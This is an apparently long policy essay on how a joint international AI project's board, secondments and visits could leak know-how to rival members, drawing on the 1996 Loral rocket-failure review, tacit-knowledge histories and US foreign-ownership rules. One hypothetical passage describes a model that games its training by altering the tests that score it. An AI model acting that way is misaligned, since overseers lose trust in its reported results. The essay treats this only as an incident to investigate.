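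The reviewers met the Chinese engineers in California in late April and in Beijing a week later, and were not convinced by their explanation. Chinese tests had reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight. The reviewers thought a single break, with no reconnection, would be "a much simpler, and more plausible, explanation". They also asked why the readings from the follow-up frame had stayed flat when they should have oscillated. The Chinese engineers had dismissed those readings as bad data.

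The reviewers therefore suggested two other possible faults, in the follow-up frame or in the feedback circuit, and recommended tests for all three explanations. Their report of about 200 pages also gave advice on quality control, tougher testing and backup parts, but contained no design for a better unit. Loral faxed a draft to Beijing on 7 May and the final version three days later, without showing either to the American government.

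About ten days after the second fax, the Chinese engineers began testing the follow-up frame. They finished in a month, and in September China Great Wall dropped its original explanation. The cause of the accident was deteriorated joints in an amplifier that should have supplied current to the follow-up frame's motor.

The reviewers seem to have reopened a possibility that Chinese engineers had ruled out too early. According to the Cox Report's chronology, the engineers listed an open circuit in the follow-up frame as a possible fault in March and dismissed it by mid-April. American officials later wrote that the reviewers had suggested causes China had apparently not considered, which fits poorly with that chronology. One reviewer thought that without the review, China Great Wall "would have sold that one down the line", meaning the wrong explanation.

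### How Loral's safeguards failed

Loral already had a security committee to protect its secrets, because European companies owned 49% of Loral. The committee learned of the review on 11 April, before the review's first meeting. Stephen Bryen, an outside member, recommended that the State Department see any report before the Chinese did. Those present apparently agreed, but nobody took responsibility for telling Lim.

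When the reviewers first met, a Loral export-control manager told them that without a licence they could ask questions, discuss public information, and accept or reject the Chinese conclusions. Rejecting the conclusion, which this cautious-sounding advice allowed, was probably the most useful thing they did for China.

Limiting engineers to public information was not safe either, because the other side could learn where to look from what they chose to share. State Department officials said that giving a foreigner an encyclopedia article needs no licence, but that an experienced engineer who brings the same article into a technical discussion may be providing a service that needs one.

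The government found out about the review in mid-May, when a Pentagon analyst read about it in a trade newspaper. The government ordered the companies to stop, and a third round of meetings never took place.

### The earlier Hughes reviews

Hughes had already been through two such inquiries, according to an earlier chapter of the Cox Report. Two Hughes satellites exploded on Long March 2E rockets, in December 1992 and January 1995, each about 50 seconds after takeoff. Hughes engineers blamed the fairing, the shell that covers a satellite during launch. In 1993 they suggested stronger rivets and a bracket to stop the shell's two halves from overlapping.

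The Chinese side would not admit that the rocket was at fault. In May 1993 the two companies signed a statement that neither had found a flaw in its own product, and each accepted the other's finding. Hughes's representative in Beijing said, "Basically, the conclusion is no conclusion." China strengthened the fairing, but less than Hughes wanted. The next launch succeeded, but the one after that failed in much the same way as before. According to FlightGlobal, this second failure killed six people on the ground. Hughes's chief technologist believed that his full list of changes would have prevented it.

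Hughes gave China more findings about the fairing in 1995. A Commerce Department official had approved sharing them, assuming that the fairing was part of the satellite, and later called this a mistake. China's missiles did not use fairings at the time, so the fix itself had little immediate military value. The Pentagon also objected that Hughes had helped China correct its calculations of the stresses on a rocket in flight.

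The US Air Force's handbook for launch monitors had already warned that technology transfer was most likely after an accident, because both sides want explanations and ask technical questions. In 1995, a Hughes engineer told a visiting CIA analyst how this had happened at the company. Hughes's licence limited its contacts with the Chinese, but after the crash, the analyst recalled, "people rolled up their sleeves" and talked freely.

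### How much China gained

American agencies disagreed about the damage from the Intelsat 708 review.

| Assessment | Main judgement |
|---|---|
| CIA, June 1996 | The report disclosed no significant missile technology |
| Defense Department, August 1996 | Potential for moderate harm to national security |
| State Department, March 1997 | The information could significantly improve the guidance system's production and reliability |
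| Pentagon export-control agency, May 1997 | A serious violation, likely to make Chinese rockets and missiles more reliable |
| Interagency team, July 1998 | China may have found the cause sooner; its exposure to Western diagnostic methods was the greatest concern |

The agencies disagreed partly because the CIA considered only whether the report would help China's ballistic missiles, while the interagency team also asked what Chinese engineers had learned about investigating failures.

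The Cox committee went further and judged that China could adapt the guidance unit for a new mobile missile. The interagency team thought this unlikely, as did Lewis Franklin, a former missile intelligence specialist, in a Stanford critique of the report (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, *The Cox Committee Report*, 1999). Franklin called the judgement overly speculative because road transport and greater acceleration when fired put more strain on a mobile missile's parts than a space rocket's parts undergo.

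Franklin also doubted that China would have stayed with the wrong explanation for good, since some of its junior engineers must have noticed that it didn't fit the data. He accepted the interagency team's view that the review may have helped China find the cause sooner. He thought China gained more from the reviewers' example of rigorous fault-finding than from the particular information they passed on. He added that reliable Chinese rockets were no bad thing for the United States, since they mostly launched American-built satellites.

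Loral said in its defence that its engineers had run no tests, supplied no test data and conveyed no significant technology. It said the Chinese alone had traced the crash to a defective solder joint, a "low-tech" matter, and that the reviewers had agreed with them. The Chinese may well have traced it alone, but Loral's claim that the reviewers agreed leaves out their doubts about where the break was. The Chinese government also denied that American experts had led it to the cause, in a rebuttal published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1999).

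China's later launch record doesn't settle whether the reviewers' advice made its rockets more reliable. Kan counts 28 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and October 2003. In 1997 China listed 44 corrective actions, which covered everything the reviewers had recommended. But many of these were improvements to testing and quality control that any launch company might have made after so many failures.

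### Settlements and stricter rules

The Justice Department investigated Loral and Hughes but did not prosecute either company. In January 2002 Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement without admitting or denying the charges. At the time it was the largest fine an American company had paid under the Arms Export Control Act, according to USINFO's *Customs Service Probe Hits Loral With $20 Million Fine* (2002). About $6 million of the settlement went towards better export controls.

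Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000, settled for $32 million in March 2003. Satellite Today's *Export Missteps Spur Reforms* (2003) reports that $20 million of this was in cash, of which Hughes paid $15 million. The companies had faced 123 charges, covering the 1995 and 1996 failures and other matters, according to SpaceNews. They acknowledged that the charges were serious and said they regretted not obtaining licences.

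Congress had already changed the law so that, from March 1999, the State Department again licensed all satellite exports, a job it had largely lost to the Commerce Department in 1996. Companies now needed a licence to take part in a launch failure investigation and had to pay for Pentagon monitors.

The rules soon affected countries that had nothing to do with the case. Johnston and colleagues report that the State Department applied the licensing procedures to close allies such as France and Canada, and that Stanford University withdrew from an international research project because of them. European satellite makers saw a chance to take American customers. Congress allowed the rules to be partly relaxed in 2013, but not for exports to China.

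### Why rejecting an explanation helps

Suppose a machine has failed and there are ten equally likely causes, each taking a month to test. Engineers who test them one at a time will need five and a half months on average to find the right one. If a reviewer can rule out seven of them from the data, the average falls to two months.

Outside help in finding the cause of a failure is more useful if the engineers have settled on the wrong one. Without it, they will stop looking, repair a part that was working, and perhaps learn of their mistake only when the next machine fails. The Chinese team was in roughly this position in April 1996. Avoiding one rocket failure can save a satellite worth far more than the tests.

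Questions can also pass on know-how. When a reviewer asked why the follow-up frame's readings were flat, the Chinese engineers learned that those readings mattered. Loral seems to have understood this risk, because on 3 April it had proposed licence terms for two other launches that barred its staff from commenting or asking questions during a failure analysis.

Engineers who learn during an inquiry to reject any explanation that doesn't fit all the data can also apply that rule to their next rocket, or to a missile. People pick up such habits largely by working together, so Chinese engineers would have learned them even if the final report had left out sensitive passages.

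### An inquiry into an AI failure

Suppose a joint project's new model starts to cheat on programming tasks by altering the tests that score it. The staff first blame the training data, but reviewers notice that the cheating began before the model had seen the suspect data, and they trace it to how one group of tasks assigns rewards. A rival that learns this, and whose own model cheats the same way, could skip the data and examine its rewards without having seen any of the project's tasks or code. Checking each explanation it skipped might otherwise have taken a large training run.

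The comparison is imperfect because the rocket belonged to China and every comment was about a machine its engineers could repair, whereas a rival member should have no frontier model of its own. The danger is greater if the member has a secret programme or later leaves the project. The closest parallel to the 1996 case would be a member bringing the project a faulty model of its own and asking for help. The project might find it hard to refuse if the fault threatened people in other countries.

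The board needs to know the basic facts of the incident and the repair, whether other models have the same fault, and whether the stated cause explains all the evidence. It rarely needs the list of rejected causes, the tests that eliminated them, or the reviewers' general advice on training. The board can learn that the staff have found the cause without learning that their first two explanations were wrong.

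Directors will have questions about the report, and the answers can reveal what it left out. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one explanation from about a thousand. The project could ask directors to submit questions in writing and review the answers as a set, since each might look harmless alone.

A report can also be too vague. The 1993 statement by Hughes and China Great Wall protected both companies' reputations, and the fairing failed again. Directors should at least learn which broad part of the process went wrong, such as the data, the rewards, the safeguards or human supervision. Otherwise staff could avoid admitting a mistake, and the board might approve another run with the same fault.

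Someone must also have the authority to hold back a report until the project has checked it. On 10 May 1996, Loral's export-control manager told the review's secretary that the report could not go out without government approval. The secretary said he understood but faxed the final version to Beijing the same day.

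## Know-how that passes between people rather than documents

The Chinese rocket engineers learned partly from watching how the American reviewers worked, and A. Q. Khan left the Netherlands with three years' experience as well as drawings. So a rival member of a joint project could learn a good deal without seeing any secret papers, if its staff spent enough time with the other members' staff. How much it learned would depend on how much of building frontier AI relies on tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that people learn from working with experts and find hard to write down.

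The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) uses the term a little more widely, to cover knowledge that scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot put into words or diagrams, or simply haven't. Scientists could therefore explain some of their tacit knowledge if somebody asked the right question.

### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. This laser, which became known as the TEA laser, cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built a simple one could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at the five North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser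 from written sources alone, even with internal reports, though several had tried. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it", but never enough to let others do it.

The laboratories that succeeded had visited a working laser, phoned the people who ran it, or taken on someone who had worked with one. One visit was often not enough, because the hosts did not know which details mattered either. One host passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found them impossible to make. Another got its laser to work with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

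The study covers a dozen laboratories and one device. Some of the early papers also left things out on purpose, which is ordinary secrecy. A French laboratory and a British government laboratory built a more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians did, so good laboratories could work out much of the know-how themselves.

### Copying the bomb

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi looked for the same pattern in nuclear weapons by studying the history of several national programmes and interviewing nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) reprints their 1995 article.

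In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed written description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it, but none of them had worked on the American project. They had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent the bomb.

Britain also had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. Some of them wrote a manual from memory so that Britain would not have to repeat the laboratory's work. They knew what the finished parts should look like, but often not how to make them. A 1944 plan had allowed for fewer than 400 staff at a British atomic research establishment, but by early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. It took five years to reach its first test.

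Reading the files was not enough even inside the United States. When the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its cleared staff could read what Los Alamos had written, but the two laboratories were on bad terms. None of Livermore's tests succeeded until March 1955. Having to rely on the files was only part of the reason, since Livermore had also deliberately tried something different in its first designs.

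Chinese scientists remembered the Soviet weapons designers sent to help them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". A host would want its staff to be almost that reticent when a rival's representatives are in the room. China still tested a bomb after about nine years.

This evidence has weaknesses, most of which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Every country had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Some of the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed wanted nuclear testing to continue, which gave them a reason to stress judgement that only testing could teach. The first tests outside the United States also all seem to have worked. The lack of tacit knowledge probably added years of work and a great many staff to these countries' programmes, but it did not stop them from building the bomb.

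Iraq is a better example of missing know-how helping to stop a nuclear weapons programme. From the mid-1970s it bought specialised furnaces, presses and computer programs, and searched the published literature thoroughly. By 1991 it still had no finished weapon design, partly because it lacked skilled people. Israel had also bombed its reactor in 1981.

### Failed transfers of biological weapons

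Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a specialist on biological weapons, thinks know-how is an even greater obstacle in her field, because living organisms are less predictable than metals. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) review her book on five biological weapons programmes in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. The American and Soviet governments both had long delays and repeated failures when they moved development or production between their own sites. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had similar trouble after moving its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

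According to *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley 2012), secrecy makes know-how even harder to pass on, because people in a hidden programme cannot share what they learn as freely. This would also hamper a member state that ran a secret programme at home alongside the joint AI project. A few of its engineers might return with useful skills but be able to teach only a handful of colleagues.

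One of the reviewers, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, objects that the book never defines success. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet plant at Sverdlovsk, and he thinks it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the town. Yet the Soviet programme kept struggling for years to make anthrax into a proper battlefield weapon. The same objection applies to AI, because a rival without the project's know-how might build a clumsy, expensive model that no company would buy but that could still be good enough to attack a power grid.

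### Centrifuges spread anyway

The strongest evidence against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier comes from uranium centrifuges, although that story begins with one man's memory. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist captured in the Second World War, helped the Soviet Union develop a simple, reliable centrifuge. The Soviets released him in 1956 without notes or reports. "I had it in my head," he later said, according to Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*. Between 1958 and 1960 he rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia.

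After that, the know-how spread easily. The American company Union Carbide assigned no more than 15 people to work on a faster centrifuge based on the Soviet design. Within 15 months they could make every part and run a group of linked machines, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). The improvements Zippe brought west, such as letting the rotor spin on the tip of a needle, were clever but ordinary engineering. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, notes that they needed no special materials.

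Scott Kemp, a former adviser to the US State Department, has studied 21 centrifuge programmes. He concludes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly every state could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help. Fourteen countries have done so with very modest technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Kemp told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, but that states still have to know how to run a research programme, which he says Libya and possibly Iraq did not.

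These findings are more consistent with the bomb histories than they seem, because know-how is scarcest when a technology is new. By the 1980s, ordinary factories could make a centrifuge designed in the 1960s. A joint AI project would always be working on new methods, but its older ones would become easier for outsiders to reproduce every year.

In 1964 Union Carbide also estimated how long a country would need to develop a small secret enrichment plant. An advanced industrial country such as Sweden or Japan would take eight years alone, or five with some technical knowledge of American work. A less developed country such as Brazil or India would take nine years alone, or seven with that knowledge. The knowledge would save the advanced country three years and the less developed one two, presumably because the advanced country's engineers can make better use of it.

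### How a seat could carry know-how

A director who gives two days to each quarterly meeting spends eight days a year on the project, mostly reading and listening. An engineer on secondment from a member government does hands-on work in the project's laboratories for about 220 days a year and will learn far more. The table lists five ways that taking part in governance could pass on know-how, starting with the one closest to the work.

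| Channel | What a rival could learn | Safeguard | Cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | How to run and repair a large training run | Place secondees outside training, and bar them from AI development at home for some years | The project loses useful staff, and can hardly enforce the ban after they leave |
| Site visit | How the staff organise the work, and details they mention in passing | Agree the route and subjects, and provide an escort who does not do the work | The visitor sees only what the host has prepared |
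| Technical committee | How the staff reason about a problem | Show the committee finished work instead of live problems | The committee catches mistakes late |
| Directors' questions | Facts that nobody had written down | Take questions in writing and have a separate office answer them | Answers come slowly, and directors cannot easily follow them up |
| Reports on abandoned ideas | Which experiments to skip | Say that the staff considered alternatives, without listing them | Directors cannot tell whether the staff dropped a safer method too soon |

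How much a visitor learns depends heavily on what they already know. In the laser study, only four of the twelve links through which know-how travelled involved somebody moving for a long period. Visits and phone calls were enough for the rest because the people making them already worked on lasers. A diplomat could walk through a data centre and learn almost nothing, while an engineer who had trained large models until the year before might learn a lot from one remark about why a run had failed. But the engineer is also the person a member would most want to send, because a diplomat could not tell whether the staff were hiding something.

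A technical committee could be worse for secrecy than its place in the table suggests. If its members met the same engineers every month, they would learn how those engineers think, much as the Chinese rocket engineers did in only two rounds of meetings.

The laser scientists could guard their advantage without refusing visits, by answering questions but volunteering nothing. One told Collins, "I've always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." This works because visitors do not know what to ask. But if a joint project's staff treated directors the same way, directors would hear about a failed safety test only if they happened to ask. The founding agreement would have to list what the staff must tell the board without being asked, and leave them free to say nothing more about methods.

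Reports on abandoned ideas give the least direct contact with the work, but they may be more valuable to a rival than a site visit. The Soviet bomb team pursued fewer approaches at once because it knew which ones had worked for the Americans. Knowing that something is possible also helps. The French government doubted that anyone but a superpower could build a bomb until Britain tested one in 1952. A joint board could not keep its members from learning what is possible, since they would have to know what the project's models can do.

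Passing on know-how also takes a lot of the experts' time, so a project is less likely to do it by accident. In the year after the laser was announced, one of its inventors travelled 86,000 miles to conferences and lectures, and his own development work stopped. A project's engineers are unlikely to spend that much time on a director from a rival state unless somebody orders them to.

### Does frontier AI depend on know-how?

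AI companies behave as though know-how moves with people. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal with the start-up Character.AI, which licensed its technology to Google and brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. The next year Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and other competitors, with some offers reportedly worth $100 million or more. California law bars most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor, so a researcher there can change laboratories within days.

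High pay is weak evidence of tacit knowledge, because a company might just want a talented person or hope to weaken a competitor. But staff move steadily between American laboratories, which gives those laboratories a way to learn from each other that a Chinese laboratory mostly lacks. A joint project that accepted Chinese secondees in its training teams would open that route to China.

Rivals have matched some methods quickly without know-how passed from person to person. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It described the training only in outline and hid the model's full reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model ten weeks later. In January 2025 it released the weights of R1, with a paper that explained the model's training and described two approaches that had not worked. Within days,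 researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model for about $30.

This looks more like the spread of centrifuges than of lasers. DeepSeek's engineers knew from o1 that the approach worked, and they were skilled enough to work out how to do it. OpenAI suspected that they had also trained on its models' answers, which would have given them some help that no visit could have. The Berkeley result is weak evidence about the frontier, because a large training run can fail in ways that a $30 run cannot.

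DeepSeek's engineers were also in full practice, unlike those of a member that had closed its frontier programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that after two generations without weapons work, designers might have to reinvent much of what their predecessors knew, even with all the documents. AI engineers would probably fall behind much sooner. Secondments would therefore give a rival new information and also keep some of its engineers in practice, ready to restart a national programme.

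### When AI does the research

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a lack of human experience may be less of a barrier. Much of an experienced engineer's skill lies in recognising why something has gone wrong, and an AI research agent can read the error messages, try a repair and rerun the test, hundreds of times if necessary. A state with few experts could use such agents for much of the trial and error that the Soviet and British bomb teams had to do by hand.

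Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has long rejected the idea that new machines remove the need for skill. In January 2024 she still held that AI did not overcome the skill barrier to biological weapons, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve (George Mason University, 2024). Iraq's experience with its imported equipment supports her. But the comparison with AI has become weaker since then, because an agent can often work out why a program crashed, and a furnace offers no such help with a cracked casting. Her argument is still strong for laboratory work with living organisms, which an agent cannot handle by writing code.

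Agents also need computing power for their experiments. Suppose there are a hundred plausible ways to set up a training run, and an experienced engineer can narrow them down to five. An agent without that judgement might have to test all hundred, using twenty times as much computing power. For a state short of chips, that could be as serious an obstacle as a shortage of engineers.

The project's own AI agents might have that judgement. If the staff trained them on the project's code and experimental results, much of the engineers' unwritten knowledge would end up in the model weights. Zippe had to travel to Virginia and work there for two years to pass on what he knew, but a thief could copy the weights in minutes, and every copy could start work at once. The state that stole them would not need to persuade any engineer to defect, and could restart its programme even if its own experts had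 been out of practice for years.

A human engineer may try six things in an afternoon and write down only the one that worked, but an AI agent working in text can log all six, with its reasons for dropping the other five. Those logs would contain much of what the laser builders could learn only by visiting. The project would have to guard them about as closely as the model weights, but an overseer investigating an agent's misbehaviour would want to read them.

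The founders could keep the research agents inside the project and give members a separate model that had never been trained on the project's internal records. This model would be less useful for science and software than the one the project's staff used. If most of the staff came from the host state, a rival member would know that the host's citizens were working every day with a better model than the one it had received in exchange for giving up its own.

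## How American law limits foreign directors, owners and observers

Know-how passes between people, so a project that wants to keep it from a rival has to control meetings, visits and phone calls as well as documents. The United States has long imposed such controls on foreign-owned companies that work on its military secrets. A foreign owner can keep all of such a company's profits without seeing any of its secret work. A second set of American rules, on foreign investment, covers much smaller stakes in sensitive businesses and applies even to board observers who have no vote.

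### Five arrangements for a foreign-owned contractor

An American company needs a security clearance to work on classified contracts. If a foreign owner could use its position to access classified information or disrupt the work, the company cannot get a clearance until it adopts safeguards that satisfy the government. Federal regulations call this problem foreign ownership, control or influence. For most defence contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, decides which safeguards are enough.

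If a foreign firm buys 10% of an American company that builds military radar, and the shares give it no right to choose a director, a board resolution may be enough to protect classified information. In the resolution, the board names the foreign firm, describes its shares and certifies that the firm will not have access to classified information. The board confirms this every year. The firm can still vote its shares and collect dividends.

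If the foreign firm buys 25% of the company and can appoint a director, the company may need a security control agreement. The buyer's representative, known as an inside director, takes part in ordinary business decisions but is not allowed to see classified information. The company must appoint at least one outside director, an American citizen with a clearance and no earlier connection to the company or its foreign owner.

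If the firm buys 60%, it can still be represented on the board under a special security agreement. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes a typical board of three outside directors, one or two company executives with clearances, and one or two inside directors without clearances. According to briefing slides from NDIA, an association of defence companies, the outside directors must outnumber the inside directors. The firm therefore cannot control the board, even though it owns most of the shares.

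The company can also lose some of its secret work because of this agreement. The government may have to decide that access is consistent with the national interest before the company can see the most sensitive material, such as top secret papers or nuclear weapons data. In 2018 Congress dropped this requirement for some companies with British, Canadian or Australian owners.

The strictest arrangements are the proxy agreement and the voting trust. Three government-approved American citizens with security clearances take over the foreign owner's votes and sit on the board, where the owner has no representative. In a voting trust, they also take legal title to the shares. They run the company without instructions from the owner, though the owner usually keeps a veto over a few drastic steps, such as a merger, bankruptcy or the sale of most of the assets. The radar company's owner could block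 a merger with a competitor, for example, but could not choose the chief executive.

A company under a proxy agreement or voting trust can compete for any classified contract without a government decision about the national interest. An owner that gives up its say in the company may therefore earn more from it, and a commercial investor might well accept that exchange. It would suit a rival member of a joint AI project poorly, because that member would want a seat mainly for the influence, so the special security agreement is the closer model for such a project.

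### Keeping the owner at a distance

Under every arrangement except a board resolution, the company must set up a Government Security Committee made up of the outside directors or proxy holders and executives who have clearances. Inside directors cannot join. The committee oversees the company's security officer and ensures that any breach is investigated and reported. DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year, and the committee's chair sends the agency an annual report, which must describe even accidental breaches. The agreements expire after five years.

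Other rules limit informal contact. The company must separate its computer networks from the owner's and follow an approved plan for emails, phone calls and video meetings with the owner. It generally cannot share an address with the owner. Under a special security agreement, the committee decides how much notice the owner's staff must give before a routine business visit. Under a proxy agreement, no visit from the owner counts as routine.

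*Defense Industrial Security*, a 1996 report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, examined these agreements at 14 companies and found that most permitted some risk of foreign control or unauthorised access. Companies under special security agreements were not supposed to receive the most highly classified information, but the Defense Department had authorised it for 12 of the 33. The rules have changed since then, but the people running a joint project would face the same temptation to relax its limits whenever they needed a particular company or expert.

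In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending some of these rules to many contractors that do only unclassified work. They would have to disclose who ultimately owns them and, where necessary, adopt safeguards, according to Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026). The Federal Register's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026) gives 6 July as the deadline for public comments. The change could affect AI companies that sell ordinary office tools to the armed forces.

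### A British owner with two seats out of ten

BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence company, owns an American subsidiary, BAE Systems, Inc., which had sales of $18.6 billion in 2025. The subsidiary does some of the most sensitive work in the American defence industry under a special security agreement.

BAE Systems' *Outside Directors* lists the ten members of the subsidiary's board. Five are outside directors, including Gina Haspel, a former head of the CIA, and the chair, Jonathan Greenert, a retired admiral who led the US Navy. Three are the subsidiary's own executives. The British parent owns the whole company, but only its chief executive, Charles Woodburn, and its chief financial officer, Brad Greve, represent it on the board. Greve was born in Oklahoma, but he counts as an inside director because he works for the parent.

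According to BAE Systems' *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the agreement also requires the outside directors to put American national security ahead of the interests of the company and its shareholders when they conflict. A joint AI project could similarly require some directors to put its secrecy rules ahead of the wishes of any member state.

Michael Turner, then the parent's chief executive, described the arrangement from the owner's side in a 2006 speech, published in the Economic Club's *Excerpts from the Signature Event featuring Michael Turner* (2006). He said that he and his British colleagues saw the subsidiary's financial results, but "many areas of technology, product, and program are not visible to us". He knew the British and American parts of the company were duplicating research, and he thought both would do better if their best people could work together. Turner was arguing for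 the United States to share more technology with Britain, so he had a reason to stress the arrangement's drawbacks. The United States has since relaxed its export licensing for Britain, which may have reduced them.

The separation also affects Tom Arseneault, who runs the American subsidiary and is a director of the British parent. When the parent's board discusses its American business, he may know things that he cannot tell the other directors voting on it.

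Like Eurodif's partners, the British parent could judge the business fairly well from its financial results. A director voting on whether to release an AI model would need more information than that.

The British government has its own safeguard, a special share that keeps the parent company under British control, and most of the parent's directors must be British. Each government therefore protects what matters most to it in the part of the business on its own territory, and the two governments are close allies. A Chinese state-owned company would have much more trouble getting a special security agreement, because officials must consider both government ownership and any record of spying on the United States.

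### Why an observer can matter more than a vote

The clearance rules apply only to companies that do classified work, but the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can review foreign investments in any industry. It can attach conditions to a deal or refer it to the president, who can block it. Until the law changed in 2018, the committee mostly reviewed deals that gave a foreigner control. Since February 2020 it has also been able to review small stakes in businesses that deal with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data.

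No stake is too small for review, and some of the official examples involve investments of 4% or 5%. Under the rule in FindLaw's *Covered investment*, a small stake in one of these businesses becomes reviewable if it brings any one of the following:

- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, an observer seat, or the right to nominate someone to either;
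- a part in certain decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares.

A foreign investor with a 4% stake could therefore vote at every shareholders' meeting without making the stake reviewable, but a board observer seat would make it reviewable even if the observer had no vote. This makes sense if the worry is what the investor might learn, since an observer may read the board's papers and hear the directors discuss them. A joint project that took away a rival's vote but let its representative attend board meetings would do very little to protect the project's secrets.

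An investor's right to technical information counts even if the investor never asks for any, as the Treasury explained in the Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). An investor can also have a part in decisions without a vote if it can advise the people who decide, under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Involvement* (2020). A joint AI board would deal with research budgets, access to critical technologies and cyber security, which are among the decisions that count, according to FindLaw.

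The rules also give a rough test for what a company can safely tell an investor. Technical information means what someone would need to design, develop, test or produce a critical technology, and FindLaw notes that it excludes financial results. In one official example, a company tells an investor with a 5% stake that it has finished a prototype but gives no technical details, so the investor has not gained access to technical information. A joint project could likewise tell its directors that a training run had finished, but detailed methods for testing a dangerous ability would be much harder to fit within the exception.

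This test may not work well for AI. eCFR's *Critical technologies* begins its definition with the list of American military exports and otherwise relies heavily on export controls. The Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models under export control in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May, before companies had to comply. If a training recipe is not legally a critical technology, a right to read it might not count as access to technical information. Even without that access, a board or observer seat would make the stake reviewable if the company was covered for another reason, such as the personal data it holds.

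An investor's nationality matters more than its conduct in deciding whether it is exempt from review. The Treasury at first exempted qualifying investors from Australia, Canada and Britain because those countries had close ties to American intelligence and defence companies. Some commenters suggested a "trusted investor" category for investors from other countries with good records, but the Treasury rejected the idea, so a Chinese fund could follow every rule for twenty years and still be subject to review.

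After a review, the committee can still approve an observer seat, either as it stands or on condition that the observer leaves the meeting for certain agenda items and does not receive technical papers. It can do this only because it has the power to see the terms first.

### Microsoft's observer at OpenAI

The best-known observer seat in the AI industry belonged to an American company, so the foreign investment rules did not apply. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, with almost no warning to Microsoft. After Altman returned a few days later, Microsoft received an observer seat.

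Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while competition authorities in Europe and the United States were examining its ties with the company. Microsoft told OpenAI that the new board had made enough progress that the role was no longer necessary. OpenAI then decided to have no observers and said it would keep its main partners and investors informed through regular meetings. Apple, which had reportedly been about to get a similar seat, did not take one.

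Microsoft kept its access to OpenAI's technology after leaving the boardroom, because its contracts gave it far more than an observer would normally learn. Under terms that the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and to the confidential methods used to develop them until 2030 or until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. A rule about board seats would not have covered these rights, so the founders of a joint project would need to check a member's supply contracts, research agreements and licences as carefully as its place on the board.

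### State funds that own part of AI companies

Foreign governments already own small parts of the leading American AI companies. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, joined a funding round for OpenAI in October 2024. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reports that Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as a significant investor in September 2025, turning to a source of money it had previously ignored. The fund also invested in Anthropic's next two rounds, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

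The last of these rounds, in May 2026, raised $65 billion. GIC (2026), a Singaporean state investor, co-led it and named MGX and Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, among the significant participants. The round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so all its investors together bought about 6.7% of the company, and no state fund could have bought close to a fifth in that round.

Companies usually announce who has invested in them but not what those investors may see, so the access terms of these stakes are hard to establish. The foreign investment rules give a state fund a good reason to ask for little access or influence. In an official example in the eCFR, a foreign investor holds its stake through a fund and advises the fund's managers, but gets no technical information, board or observer seat, or part in the company's decisions. Its investment is not reviewable. A state fund that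 mainly wants a return can avoid months of questions by accepting similar terms.

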